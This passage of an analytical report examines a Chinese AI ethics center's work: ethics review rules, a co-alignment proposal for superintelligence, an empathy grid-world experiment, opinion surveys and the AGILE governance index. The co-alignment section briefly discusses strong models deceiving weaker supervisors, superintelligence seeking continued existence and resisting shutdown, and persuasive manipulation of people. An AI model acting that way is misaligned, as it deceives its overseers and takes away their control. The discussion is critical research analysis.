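Some projects also need a second examination by experts whom the authorities appoint. This applies to systems that join humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health, systems that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and highly autonomous decision-making where there are risks to safety or health. A school gate with a guard beside it probably falls outside all three categories. The large language models that STREAM tested are much more likely to fall within them, because a popular chatbot could influence public opinion. But under the measures, developers can skip the second examination where other rules,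 such as those on registering generative AI, already require ethical compliance.

The review is still partly self-assessment, because the committee belongs to the organization whose work it judges. A company's lawyers and engineers may not want to block a product their employer has promised to customers. To limit this problem, the measures require organizations to ensure that committees can work independently, and require committees to register on a national platform and file annual reports. An outside service center can't carry out both the first review and the second examination of the same project. For violations, the measures refer to penalties in existing laws, such as those on data security and personal information.

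The two systems also serve different interests. CSET describes the draft as a check that technology doesn't endanger human life or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". A committee could therefore reject a project that is harmless to its users. Someone using a UNESCO-based questionnaire would be less likely to reject it.

The center's tool could still be useful under the new rules. Every application needs a risk assessment, and the measures encourage universities and companies to develop tools for risk management, evaluation and auditing. An automated report could help an inexperienced team draft its risk assessment, and the committee could then check the team's answers against the data and the design, which would remove much of the worry about unverified answers. There is no sign so far that any committee has used the tool this way.

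### The co-alignment proposal

Both the tools and the review check AI systems against standards set by people. In the 2025 paper on co-alignment, Zeng and colleagues from several sister organizations argue that this approach will not be enough for superintelligence.

Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Zeng and colleagues expect people to lose this ability once a system is much smarter than they are. Researchers have proposed using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones, but the stronger model might deceive its supervisor or have no reason to keep learning from it.

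The proposed approach combines external oversight with intrinsic alignment. External oversight leaves final decisions to humans and gives them automated tools that find where a model's values differ from theirs, explain why and help correct the difference. It also sets limits that a system may never cross. Intrinsic alignment means developing a sense of self, empathy and "theory of mind" (the ability to infer what others believe and want) in the system itself. These abilities are meant to lead the system to avoid harming people because it understands what harm is like for them.

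They consider both parts necessary, and their reasoning is good. A system that understands people well can be better at both helping and deceiving them, so empathy without oversight would be risky. Oversight alone isn't enough either, because rules can't foresee every situation and a system may obey them without understanding their purpose.

Zeng and colleagues see no logical reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for rights such as privacy and continued existence. In their view, people would therefore have to revise their values too, and humans and AI would work out a shared set over time. This would start only when AI reaches the general human level, because current systems can't take part. But the researchers want to instill empathy in AI now, while it is still controllable, and they compare this to teaching a child.

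Mutual adjustment has some merit. Human morality has changed a great deal over the centuries, so it would be odd to count a superintelligence that permanently enforced the values of 2025 as a success. But it is hard to tell a good change from a manipulated one. A superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive, and if people came to agree with it about its rights, they might have learned something or it might have talked them into it. The paper lists persuasive manipulation among the dangers but offers no test for telling the two apart.

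It also leaves open who decides when humans and an AI disagree. If humans have the final say, they can refuse any right the AI asks for, and the AI will do most of the adjusting. If they can't refuse, oversight has failed. The fixed limits, such as human safety, would settle some conflicts, but hardly one about whether people may switch off an AI that wants to keep running.

The plan depends heavily on the empirical assumption that empathy instilled in a weak system survives as the system becomes far more capable. The paper reports no experiment on this, and Zeng and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees harmony between humans and superintelligence. They cite work on agents with empathy and theory of mind as early support, but that work concerns very small systems.

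### An agent that breaks a vat to save a child

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) based an experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* on an old Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The story combines two moral demands, because smashing a vat is normally wrong but is right in this case.

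The researchers turned it into a simulation on a 7-by-5 grid. An agent, a simple learning program, can move in four directions, stay still or smash every vat next to it. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no points for saving anyone and loses none for breaking things. The agent can also get stuck in a vat until the round ends, which gives it experience of how being trapped affects its own prospects.

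The team added "self-imagination" to make the agent take account of vats and people. The program generates imaginary tasks by assigning random rewards. For each task i, it learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), which estimates the future reward available after taking action a in situation s. The average of these values over many random tasks roughly measures how many useful options the agent still has, which is very few if it is stuck in a vat.

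The program then compares each action with doing nothing, written as ∅. A penalty for side effects counts only the losses:

R_side = (1/N) × Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

N is the number of imaginary tasks. For empathy, the program makes the same comparison from the position of the other person, s′, and counts gains as well as losses:

R_emp = (1/N) × Σ (Qᵢ(s′, a) − Qᵢ(s′, ∅))

Freeing someone from a vat greatly increases that person's options, so the empathy term is large. The total reward combines both terms with the points from the original task, R_task:

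R_total = (R_task − α × R_side + β × R_emp) / ((α + β) / 2)

The weights α and β determine how much damage and empathy count. Tong and colleagues tried the method in six layouts. They compared it with a standard learning method, the deep Q-network (DQN), which is trained only to earn points, and with Empathy DQN, an earlier method in which the agent judges another's situation by its own strategy. The table gives the results for the standard DQN and the full method.

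| Layout | Rescues, standard DQN | Rescues, full method | Vats left intact, standard DQN | Vats left intact, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat in the way, nobody trapped | – | – | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Vat in the way, person inside | 98.7% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Person trapped off to the side | 0.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | – | – | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| C-shaped layout, person trapped | 0.3% | 99.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
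| Rescue that needs a detour | 3.5% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 51.9% |

The full method saved the person almost every time, even when this meant taking a longer route. The standard DQN did so reliably in only one layout, where the occupied vat stood on the shortest path to the goal and the agent would have smashed it anyway. An observer who saw only this layout would think the standard DQN as kind as the full method, which is a good reason to test a system in several situations before drawing conclusions about its values. Empathy DQN also rescued people close to its route but did poorly when it had to go out of its way.

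The team then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With only the penalty for side effects, the agent's rescue rate was at most 0.3% in any layout. With only the empathy term, the rate was at least 99.8%, but when nobody was in danger the agent smashed nearly every vat in its way. This is fairly strong evidence that, within this small world, the empathy term produces the rescues and the penalty protects empty vats.

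The method protects the vats less well than the paper suggests. The paper credits it with avoiding side effects in all six layouts, and the drawing of the C-shaped layout without a person shows the agent walking around the vats, but on average only two thirds of the vats in that layout survived. In the layout that needs a detour, the full method left 51.9% of the vats intact, slightly fewer than the 56.1% left by the version without any penalty.

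The design also limits the findings. The agent sees the whole grid and the trapped person never moves. The figures come from the last 100 rounds of training in each layout, so they don't show whether the agent would rescue someone in a new one. The researchers choose the weights α and β, so they help decide how the agent ranks people, property and its task. When both weights were as low as 1, the agent could go back to smashing empty vats to save a few steps. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that their mechanism doesn't require the agent to understand human morality.

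Using options as a stand-in for well-being is also questionable. It works for a child in a vat, who needs to get out. But a six-year-old behind a locked school gate has fewer options than one on the road outside, so by this measure opening the gate might well count as a rescue, even though the child is safer inside.

### Related experiments and what they can show

*A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a grid world that recognizes when another agent has a false belief about its surroundings and helps it avoid danger. The researchers varied the starting positions and walls at random. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) presents a model of an agent that shares another's feelings. The model draws on artificial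 pain and the brain's mirror neuron system.

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model. When the agent perceives distress in another, a simulated emotional region suppresses the program's equivalent of dopamine, which gives the agent a motive to help. The team tested the model in a rescue task, a multi-agent game and interactions between robots. Agents with higher empathy settings were more willing to interrupt their own tasks. The researchers limit their claim to care and harm, leaving out other parts of morality such as fairness and loyalty. They also point out that human empathy can favor relatives and members of one's own group. An agent that helps whoever it empathizes with most could have the same fault.

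None of these four papers names the center. The two from 2022 list the Institute of Automation's Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence as their first affiliation. The 2024 and 2025 papers come from BrainCog Lab, the Key Laboratory, Beijing-AISI and Long-term AI, together with university departments. Zeng and Lu co-authored all four. The center promoted the theory-of-mind study on its site in *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) as an effort towards "Brain-inspired Ethical AI", but credited the work to Zeng's team. Most of the experiments that fit the center's third research plan therefore belong to its sister bodies.

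Small simulations can show whether a mechanism can produce a behavior and which part of the mechanism is responsible. They provide much less evidence about products. A chatbot has no position on a grid to compare with someone else's, and its designers can't list in advance everyone an answer might affect. A deployed system would usually have to work out even the vat experiment's most basic input, the exact position of the one person who needs help. A useful next step would be to train the agent on some layouts and test it on others, then add a second trapped person when there is time to save only one.

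## Surveys of opinion in China on strong AI and on pausing AI development

The center has run two online surveys, both with the Center for Long-term AI, to ask people in China what they think of AI. The first, in 2021, was about strong AI. The second, in spring 2023, was about an international call to pause the training of the most powerful AI models.

Most respondents in 2021 wanted strong AI, but most also thought it posed a risk to human existence. In 2023, respondents split almost evenly over a pause in AI development, and nine in ten supported compulsory safety rules. Neither sample represents the Chinese public, and some of the most striking figures depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

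### The 2021 survey on strong AI

In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report on 1,032 valid questionnaires completed between 18 May and 14 July 2021, almost two years before publication. They see the age of the data as an advantage because few people were discussing strong AI in 2021, which made respondents more likely to give their own first thoughts.

The team shared an anonymous 13-question online form on the messaging app WeChat, through groups of friends and the feed that a user's contacts see. Respondents could skip questions. The survey mainly targeted young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI. About 29% of respondents did AI research or development, 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other occupations. Four Chinese AI and computing organizations also helped the team recruit 63 experts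 who held honors such as fellowships.

Zeng and Sun set a high bar for strong AI. It has to match or surpass humans in all respects, so the term covers both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The main questions, in the report's English, and the answers were:

- **"Do you think Strong AI can be achieved?"** Over 76% of the AI researchers and developers said yes, and other groups did not differ significantly.
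- **"Do you think Strong AI should be developed?"** 77.13% said yes. Support was lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64%, or about 35 of 55 people.
- **"Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?"** 68.41% said yes, and people outside AI were more likely to say so than people in the field.
- **"When do you expect Strong AI to be developed?"** The most common choice was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

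About 69% thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, and about as many thought humans would be willing to coexist with it.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents must have wanted strong AI and also believed that it posed an existential risk. These views can be consistent, because the question didn't cover how likely a catastrophe was, and someone could say yes whether they put the chance at 1% or 90%. Many people might accept a small risk for large benefits, and 73% of respondents named some benefit when asked for one, most often higher productivity.

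When asked an open question about the risks of strong AI, respondents mentioned loss of control most often, sometimes with the fear that AI would enslave or destroy humanity. Many also mentioned unemployment, unfairness and a wider gap between rich and poor, which are much closer to the problems that existing AI could cause.

The experts with honors seem to have seen existential risk as real but distant. About 72% of them said that strong AI posed a risk to human existence, but only about 5% thought autonomous AI (AI that can adapt to challenges in its surroundings) could reach the human level by 2030. Another 21% chose the level of a fruit fly and 16% that of a rat, while 27% thought there would be no autonomous AI by then.

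### The claim that Chinese researchers expect strong AI later

Zeng and Sun conclude that people in China expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere do. They cite the 89.08% of respondents who chose a date up to and including "after 2120", and compare this with a foreign survey in which, as they describe it, 90% of AI scholars expected strong AI by around 2109.

The comparison doesn't work because "after 2120" has no end date, so the 89% would include someone who expected strong AI in the year 3000. The figure shows only that roughly one respondent in nine did not pick a date. Corvino and Li (2024) misread it in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, citing it as if around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

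Some respondents probably chose "after 2120" as a polite way of saying "never". Among AI researchers and developers, about 88% chose a date, although only a little over 76% had said strong AI was possible. Doubters who skipped the question on dates could explain part of this gap.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an international survey of AI researchers, found that respondents from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The median for China was 28 years, or the mid-2040s. The most common answer in the center's survey, 2050, also does not look late by international standards. An international survey of AI researchers in October 2023 gave 2047 as the date for human-level AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

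### The 2023 survey on a pause

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The center's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the views of 566 people who had answered an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April. They came from most of China's provinces, but the report doesn't explain how the team found them. They were unusually familiar with the subject, as 92% already knew about "giant AI models" and 85% had used related products at least occasionally.

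The answers on a pause were:

- 27.39% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4;
- 5.65% wanted a six-month pause on all research on large models;
- 30.57% did not support a pause;
- 29.51% did not believe that a pause would work.

These groups add up to 93%, and the report doesn't describe the rest. In total, 33% favored one of the two kinds of pause. The last two groups make up 60%, but they can't all be counted as opponents, because a person who thinks a pause would fail may still wish it could succeed. Some respondents wrote that stopping was unrealistic, and one called the letter "just a show". Others objected to the goal itself, because they thought large models did more good than harm or were too weak to be dangerous.

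Supporters of a pause worried that nobody could explain how models like GPT-4 work, that people would misuse them and that regulators couldn't keep up. They also feared job losses and the destruction of humanity, so their support reflected more than concern about existential risk.

Respondents agreed much more on whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Overall, 90.81% said yes, as did 82.66% of those who opposed a pause. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed a pause and 81.43% supported a mandatory framework. One sentence in the report wrongly implies that 45.71% of all opponents of a pause worked on large models, but a later passage gives the figure correctly.

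The subgroups appear to be very small. The percentages for people who worked on large models would fit a group of 70. Among people in psychology and cognitive science, 100% supported the framework and 23.52% expected large models to affect society negatively, which would fit a group of 17 with four people giving the negative answer. Zeng and colleagues treat the greater pessimism of people outside AI as a lesson for AI researchers, but a handful of answers is weak support for that lesson.

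Zeng, the lead author, had signed the letter and thought the pause necessary, according to an interview with him in the newspaper Wenhui Bao (Shen, 2023). Only a third of respondents agreed with him, so he doesn't seem to have steered the result towards his own position.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

In a 2021 survey, 68% of respondents said that strong AI posed an existential risk, and in a 2023 survey, 33% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so the results don't show that concern fell or that people in China fear distant dangers more than immediate ones.

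The 2021 question was about a technology that, by definition, could match or surpass humans at everything. Respondents didn't have to decide whether any existing system was close to that, or give anything up. The 2023 question was about a specific measure with an obvious downside, and it mentioned GPT-4, which many people didn't consider dangerous. Someone could believe that strong AI might wipe out humanity in 2100 and still see no point in delaying GPT-4's successor by six months.

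The wording probably inflated support for the mandatory framework too, since few people object to ethics and safety in general. The question did not specify what the framework would require, who would enforce it or what it would cost. American polls that Corvino and Li collected suggest how much such details matter. In one, 82% of US adults supported government regulation of AI, but in another only 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Different organizations ran the polls, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

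In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, and asked them to weigh existential risk against present-day harms such as privacy loss, which neither of the center's surveys did. Among the risks of AI, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, at 27%. Existential risk received the second most, ahead of misinformation, inequality and bias. But when the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. How worried the students appear to be about existential risk from AI therefore depends on what the survey compares it with.

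### What opt-in samples can show

Both of the center's surveys used opt-in samples, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part. Pollsters who draw names at random can calculate how far chance is likely to move a result. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Of the 566 respondents, 33% supported a pause, and the standard formula gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But the formula is valid only if everyone in the population had the same chance of taking part, which isn't true of a form that spreads from friend to friend.

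A bigger sample doesn't correct for differences in who chooses to respond. Suppose half of a population favors a pause and half opposes it, and opponents are twice as likely to fill in the form. Only a third of the answers will favor a pause, whether 500 people reply or 500,000. Nobody knows which side was more likely to respond to the center's surveys, or by how much. People who share an AI ethics researcher's posts may worry about AI more than average, but people who work in AI may worry less because they know its limits or because their careers depend on it.

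Weighting the answers by the real size of each profession would help a little, because it would reduce the influence of AI researchers, who are a tiny part of the Chinese population. But it wouldn't make the few teachers or shopkeepers who answered a survey about strong AI typical of those who ignored it, and people who rarely go online would still be missing.

Researchers can do better even without polling a whole country. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Because these researchers came from a defined group, the team could check whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part. The center could have done something similar with the members of the four organizations that helped it find experts.

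The center's samples still show that fear of losing control of AI existed in China in 2021, well before ChatGPT, and that Chinese AI professionals disagreed about a pause. They also record people's reasons, which a multiple-choice poll can miss. The finding that most opponents of a pause supported mandatory rules is fairly convincing for the people who answered, because 83% is far above half. It is good evidence that people can hold both views, but not that 83% of all opponents in China do.

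Political pressure may also distort polls in China. Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian systems may give acceptable answers because they fear the security services. Such fear seems less likely to have affected the pause question. China Daily, a state newspaper, ran a comment in favor of a pause the day before the center's cut-off, and the government hadn't ordered a pause, so both answers were probably safe. Support for mandatory rules fits official policy much more closely, and some people may have said yes for that reason.

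### Whether the findings still hold

Corvino and Li came closest to repeating the pause question in China. They asked about pausing large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months, but replaced the option that a pause wouldn't work with a neutral answer. They compared their results with two American polls from 2023, by YouGov and Rethink Priorities.

| Survey | Respondents | For a pause | Against a pause |
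|---|---|---|---|
| The center, 2023 | 566 people in China, opt-in | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

Support for a pause is similar in the two Chinese samples and well below the American figures. The higher opposition among the students may only be because their survey had no option for people who thought a pause would fail, who had to choose another answer. The students are no more typical of China than the center's respondents, but the researchers recruited them differently, on forums open only to students of the two universities. This makes it less likely that the center's own contacts explain the low support.

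The later student survey also gives some support to the finding on regulation. In it, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, close to the 91% who favored a mandatory framework in the center's survey.

Recent polls confirm the finding of general optimism best. In the center's 2023 survey, 86% expected large models to affect society positively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos polling data, shows that the share of people in China who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by nine points between 2022 and 2025. That share is now above 85%, compared with less than 45% in the United States, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. China was also one of the two most excited countries in the 2025 poll, and fewer than half of its respondents said that AI made them nervous. According to Kuan's *AI monitor 2026* (2026), the 2026 poll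 again found that China leads Asia in enthusiasm.

Later surveys found much less concern than the 2021 survey, in which 68% saw an existential risk. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) draws on an online poll of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Only 13% of Generation Z respondents in China called "the dangers of artificial intelligence" a very serious problem, compared with 40% in the United States. In the 2024 student survey, 17% worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% did not.

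Neither result shows that people changed their minds. GlobeScan asked about dangers of every kind and published only the share who chose the strongest of four answers, so the 13% excludes people in China who saw a "somewhat serious" problem. The students said how worried they were, whereas the center asked whether a risk existed. A person can accept that strong AI would be dangerous without worrying about it, especially if they doubt anyone will build it. Only half of the students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. Still, the later polls make it hard to use the 68% as evidence that most people in China are worried about extinction.

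The international polls also have weaknesses. Stanford HAI warns, in discussing another global survey, that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. This would affect any comparison between China and richer countries, although the national differences in that survey remained after controlling for age and education.

Favorable answers are also hard to interpret. Asterisk argues that most polls can't distinguish enthusiasm for AI from fear of being left behind. Tens of millions of Chinese workers lost their jobs in the market reforms of the 1990s, and many people concluded that the only safe response to a new technology was to adopt it before others did. Someone who takes an AI course for fear of losing their job may sincerely tell a pollster that AI is beneficial.

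Opinion in China also varies a lot by subject. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* cites a survey in which only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies using facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. In the student survey, about 49% had little or no worry about AI's effects on their daily lives, well below the 72% of US adults in 2023.

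## Scoring countries on AI governance: the AGILE Index

Zeng's team also uses poll results like these in the AGILE Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on how they govern AI, along with counts of data centers, research papers, laws and recorded AI incidents. The United States ranked first and China second in the first edition, and they swapped places in the second. The change is awkward because the team works with Chinese public money. The published methods are detailed enough to check how much most of the inputs affect the scores. Under the team's own rules, the reason it gives for the change can explain only a small part of it.

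### The two editions

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries on 39 indicators. The countries were the G7, the five members of BRICS before its expansion (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The July 2025 edition covers 40 countries and has 43 indicators. Zeng and colleagues added nine indicators and more than 20 data sources, and dropped or merged other indicators, so a country's rank could change between editions even if its policies didn't.

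There is no sign of a 2026 edition. When researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published their own index in July 2026, they compared it with AGILE 2025. Zeng's group reused the AGILE framework in February 2025 for the Global Index for AI Safety, which scores countries on their readiness for AI safety.

### The matching rule and the four pillars

The index is based on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Zeng and colleagues want countries to govern AI enough to keep it from developing in ways that harm society, but not so much that they stifle innovation. A country with hardly any AI industry would therefore need fewer rules than the United States.

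The 2025 edition has four pillars, which divide into 17 dimensions:

- **Development level** covers research, infrastructure and industry.
- **Governance environment** covers recorded AI incidents, which lower the score, and the country's general readiness to govern, such as the quality of its institutions and digital services.
- **Governance instruments** covers strategies, governance bodies, principles, impact assessments, standards, laws and participation in international agreements.
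- **Governance effectiveness** covers public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion, open data and models, and research on governance.

The total score is the average of the four pillars, so it doesn't measure whether governance matches development. Suppose one country scores 90 for development and 30 for instruments, while another scores 60 for both. If their other pillars are equal, they get the same total, although the first has the mismatch that the principle is meant to avoid. A country can also raise its total score by building more supercomputers, without passing any new rules.

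### How the answers become scores

For most governance instruments, the team uses public documents to answer yes-or-no questions. A country gets 100 points if it has a national AI strategy and 0 if it doesn't. Three further questions cover whether the strategy has concrete targets or plans, mentions training, and deals with ethics, so a vague strategy would lose some points.

A country earns 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force, and 50 for a public draft or a law that has passed but not yet taken effect. South Korea got 50 because its law was not due to take effect until January 2026. Indonesia got 0 because it had plans for a law but no public draft. Zeng and colleagues also accept executive orders and court precedents, since these can be as binding as statutes in some legal systems.

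Counts of patents or data centers need a different treatment, because the raw figures are on very different scales. The team's basic formula for normalization is:

score = 25 × (x − mean) / standard deviation + 50

Here x is a country's raw figure, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated across all the countries. If countries had an average of 100 data centers, with a standard deviation of 40, a country with 140 would score 75. A country with 180 would score 100, and so would one with 1,000, because the team limits scores to between 0 and 100. For many indicators, the team calculates one score from the total and another relative to population or GDP, then averages the two.

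The methods appendix gives "variance" where the formula should use the standard deviation. The variance in this example is 1,600, so using it would give the country with 140 data centers a score of 50.6 instead of 75. The score would also change if the team counted data centers in dozens. The mistake is presumably only in the write-up.

For data in which a few countries are far ahead of the rest, the team uses a second procedure, which it calls percentile-fit normalization. It sets aside part of the scores, standardizes the remainder and repeats this until there are four groups. The explanation is too short for an outsider to reproduce the procedure, which matters because the simple formula can't account for all the published results. That formula centers scores on 50, yet for governance environment rich countries average 71 and poorer countries 72. Cutting off extreme values is unlikely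 to explain so large a shift.

The team then averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into the total score. The weights are equal at each level, but the pillars contain different numbers of dimensions, so some indicators affect the total much more than others.

| Part of the 2025 index | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents | 1/4 × 1/2 | 12.5% |
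| Research on AI governance, safety and sustainable development | 1/4 × 1/5 | 5.0% |
| All AI legislation | 1/4 × 1/7 | 3.6% |
| National AI principles | 1/4 × 1/7 | 3.6% |
| A comprehensive AI law | 1/4 × 1/7 × 1/3 | 1.2% |

In the AGILE Index, incidents count more than ten times as much as a comprehensive AI law. Papers on governance, safety and sustainable development also count for more than all of a country's AI legislation. Zeng and colleagues don't explain either weighting, and both probably result from how they happened to group the indicators.

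### Filling in missing data

Some figures are missing for some countries. If the team has the previous year's figure, it increases this by the average growth rate across all countries. If average growth was 20%, a country that had 50 AI start-ups would get an estimate of 60, even if its own industry had shrunk.

When a country has no earlier figure, the team uses its score on related items instead. This has the same effect as leaving the missing item out of the average, which is reasonable when the items measure similar things, but they don't always. The indicator for public trust in AI relies on an Ipsos poll in 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 countries have no data for it. Their trust scores depend on the other indicators of social acceptance, including companies' willingness to adopt AI, which may be high even where the public distrusts it.

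### Where rich countries gain their lead

Zeng and colleagues publish average pillar scores for high-income countries and for upper-middle- and lower-middle-income countries combined. Each pillar makes up a quarter of the total score, so dividing the difference between the two groups on each pillar by four gives that pillar's contribution to the gap in total scores.

| Pillar | High-income | Other countries | Difference | Effect on the total |
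|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development level | 48 | 24 | +24 | +6.00 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 | +20 | +5.00 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | +10 | +10.00 |

High-income countries lead by ten points, six of which come from the development pillar, because these countries have more AI. Without that pillar, their lead would shrink to 5.3 points (57.3 against 52). The remaining lead comes entirely from the instruments pillar, which is the closest to what most people mean by governance.

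One of the main findings is that countries with a higher GDP per person tend to score higher. Zeng and colleagues say that economic development "often supports stronger AI governance". That may well be true, but because data centers and private investment raise a country's score, scores would rise with income even if rich countries governed AI no better than poor ones.

The poorer group has small advantages, with fewer recorded incidents and more public enthusiasm, but these are also ambiguous. The lower incident count could mean that AI does less harm there, or that fewer journalists and researchers record the harm it does.

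### Tiers, country types and incidents

The 2025 edition sorts the countries into three tiers: above 60 points, between 50 and 60, and below 50. The top tier includes China, the United States and Germany, and the middle tier includes the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden. Scores vary most in development, from 9.2 to 94.2, and in instruments, from 10.7 to 99.9.

A separate division into four types is more useful, because it shows whether governance keeps up with development:

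- **All-round leaders**, such as the United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom, score well on all four pillars.
- **Governance overachievers**, such as France, South Korea and Canada, have strong rules and institutions but are behind the leaders in AI research and in effectiveness.
- **Governance shortfallers**, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, have developed AI faster than the rules for it.
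- **Foundation seekers**, such as India and South Africa, score fairly low throughout, especially on development and instruments.

These types come closest to applying the matching principle. Ireland's government would learn more from hearing that its rules lag behind its industry than from its rank among 40 countries. But the types may not be very stable. In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues put China, the United States and the United Kingdom in a group with uneven scores because all three had a weak governance environment. A year later, they described the same three as scoring evenly.

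The AGILE Index found that recorded AI incidents rose by 104% in 2024, or by about 4,000. They rose by 80% in the United States, whose share of the total fell from 31% to 27%. The 2023 count was already almost 13 times the 2022 count. AI was certainly in wider use after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but news organizations also started writing about it far more.

### Why China overtook the United States

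In 2024 the United States scored 72.3 and China 68.5. The United States fell to second place in 2025, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mainly to a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation". They cite the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, as an example, and contrast this trend with China's "more consistent and stable" policies.

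*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) had called the order the most comprehensive US executive order on AI to date. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement directing agencies to revise or rescind policies based on the revoked order.

But under the index's rules, the repeal could hardly have dropped the United States from first place. Zeng and colleagues write that the country was drafting new comprehensive legislation, which would earn 50 points instead of 100. A comprehensive law makes up one eighty-fourth of the total, so losing 50 points on it lowers the total by about 0.6, and losing all 100 would lower it by 1.2. Even a score of zero for all AI legislation would lower the total by only 3.6, slightly less than the American lead in 2024. The repeal could have lowered the total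 more if the country also lost its marks for something like impact assessments as a result, but Zeng and colleagues mention only legislation.

The repeal would have brought the United States down to China's level on this indicator. The same edition lists China among the countries still drafting a national AI law, a status that also earns 50 points.

The methods appendix contradicts the explanation. It gives the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 because it has a comprehensive AI law in force and others in development. The edition's main score table doesn't resolve this, because it gives only one figure for legislation and doesn't break it down by indicator. The text is marked as a pre-release version, and the example may be left over from a draft written before the repeal.

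The 50 points for the United States are also doubtful. Under the index's rules, a country needs a draft that the public can read. A later revision of *Regulatory Markets* (2023) described federal AI legislation as unlikely in mid-2025, although nearly all the states had introduced their own bills. A bill in Congress could meet the rule even if it was unlikely to pass, but Zeng and colleagues don't name one.

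Several other changes could have helped China:

- **Open models:** In 2024 the two countries had similar numbers of influential open models and datasets. In 2025 China had 2,014 such models and the United States 995, while their numbers of datasets were still close.
- **New indicators:** Three of the nine additions concern public awareness of AI, expectations of it and trust in it. Chinese respondents tend to give very favorable answers to such questions.
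- **More countries:** Normalization compares each country with the average, so adding 26 countries changed everyone's scores. If the United States and China are both far enough above the new average, both score 100 and the American lead on that item disappears.

The first is a real change in what Chinese developers release, while the other two come from the design of the index. Nobody can say how much each contributed without recalculating the 2024 scores by the 2025 method. Zeng and colleagues would have done better to publish that recalculation than to single out an executive order.

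### Incidents and missing reports

The incident indicator could affect the ranking far more than any law. A 30-point difference on it changes the total score by 3.75 points, almost exactly the American lead in 2024. In that edition, Zeng and colleagues found that the United States accounted for 67% of the incidents involving the 14 countries, and China for 9.3%.

Some of this difference must be real, since American companies run many of the most widely used AI products. But if Chinese media report fewer failures, or report them in places that the databases don't cover, the missing incidents raise China's score. One of the four databases behind the 2025 indicator belongs to AI Governance Online, the center's own platform, which may help cover Chinese cases, but the edition doesn't show how many it added.

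An open press could therefore lower a country's governance score. This flaw seems more serious than the disputed marks for an American law, because it affects an eighth of the index and would reward governments for hiding problems.

### Laws on paper and words in titles

Scoring laws by whether they exist lets anyone check the answer and leaves the researchers little room to favor a country. But a law that nobody enforces gets the same score as one that works.

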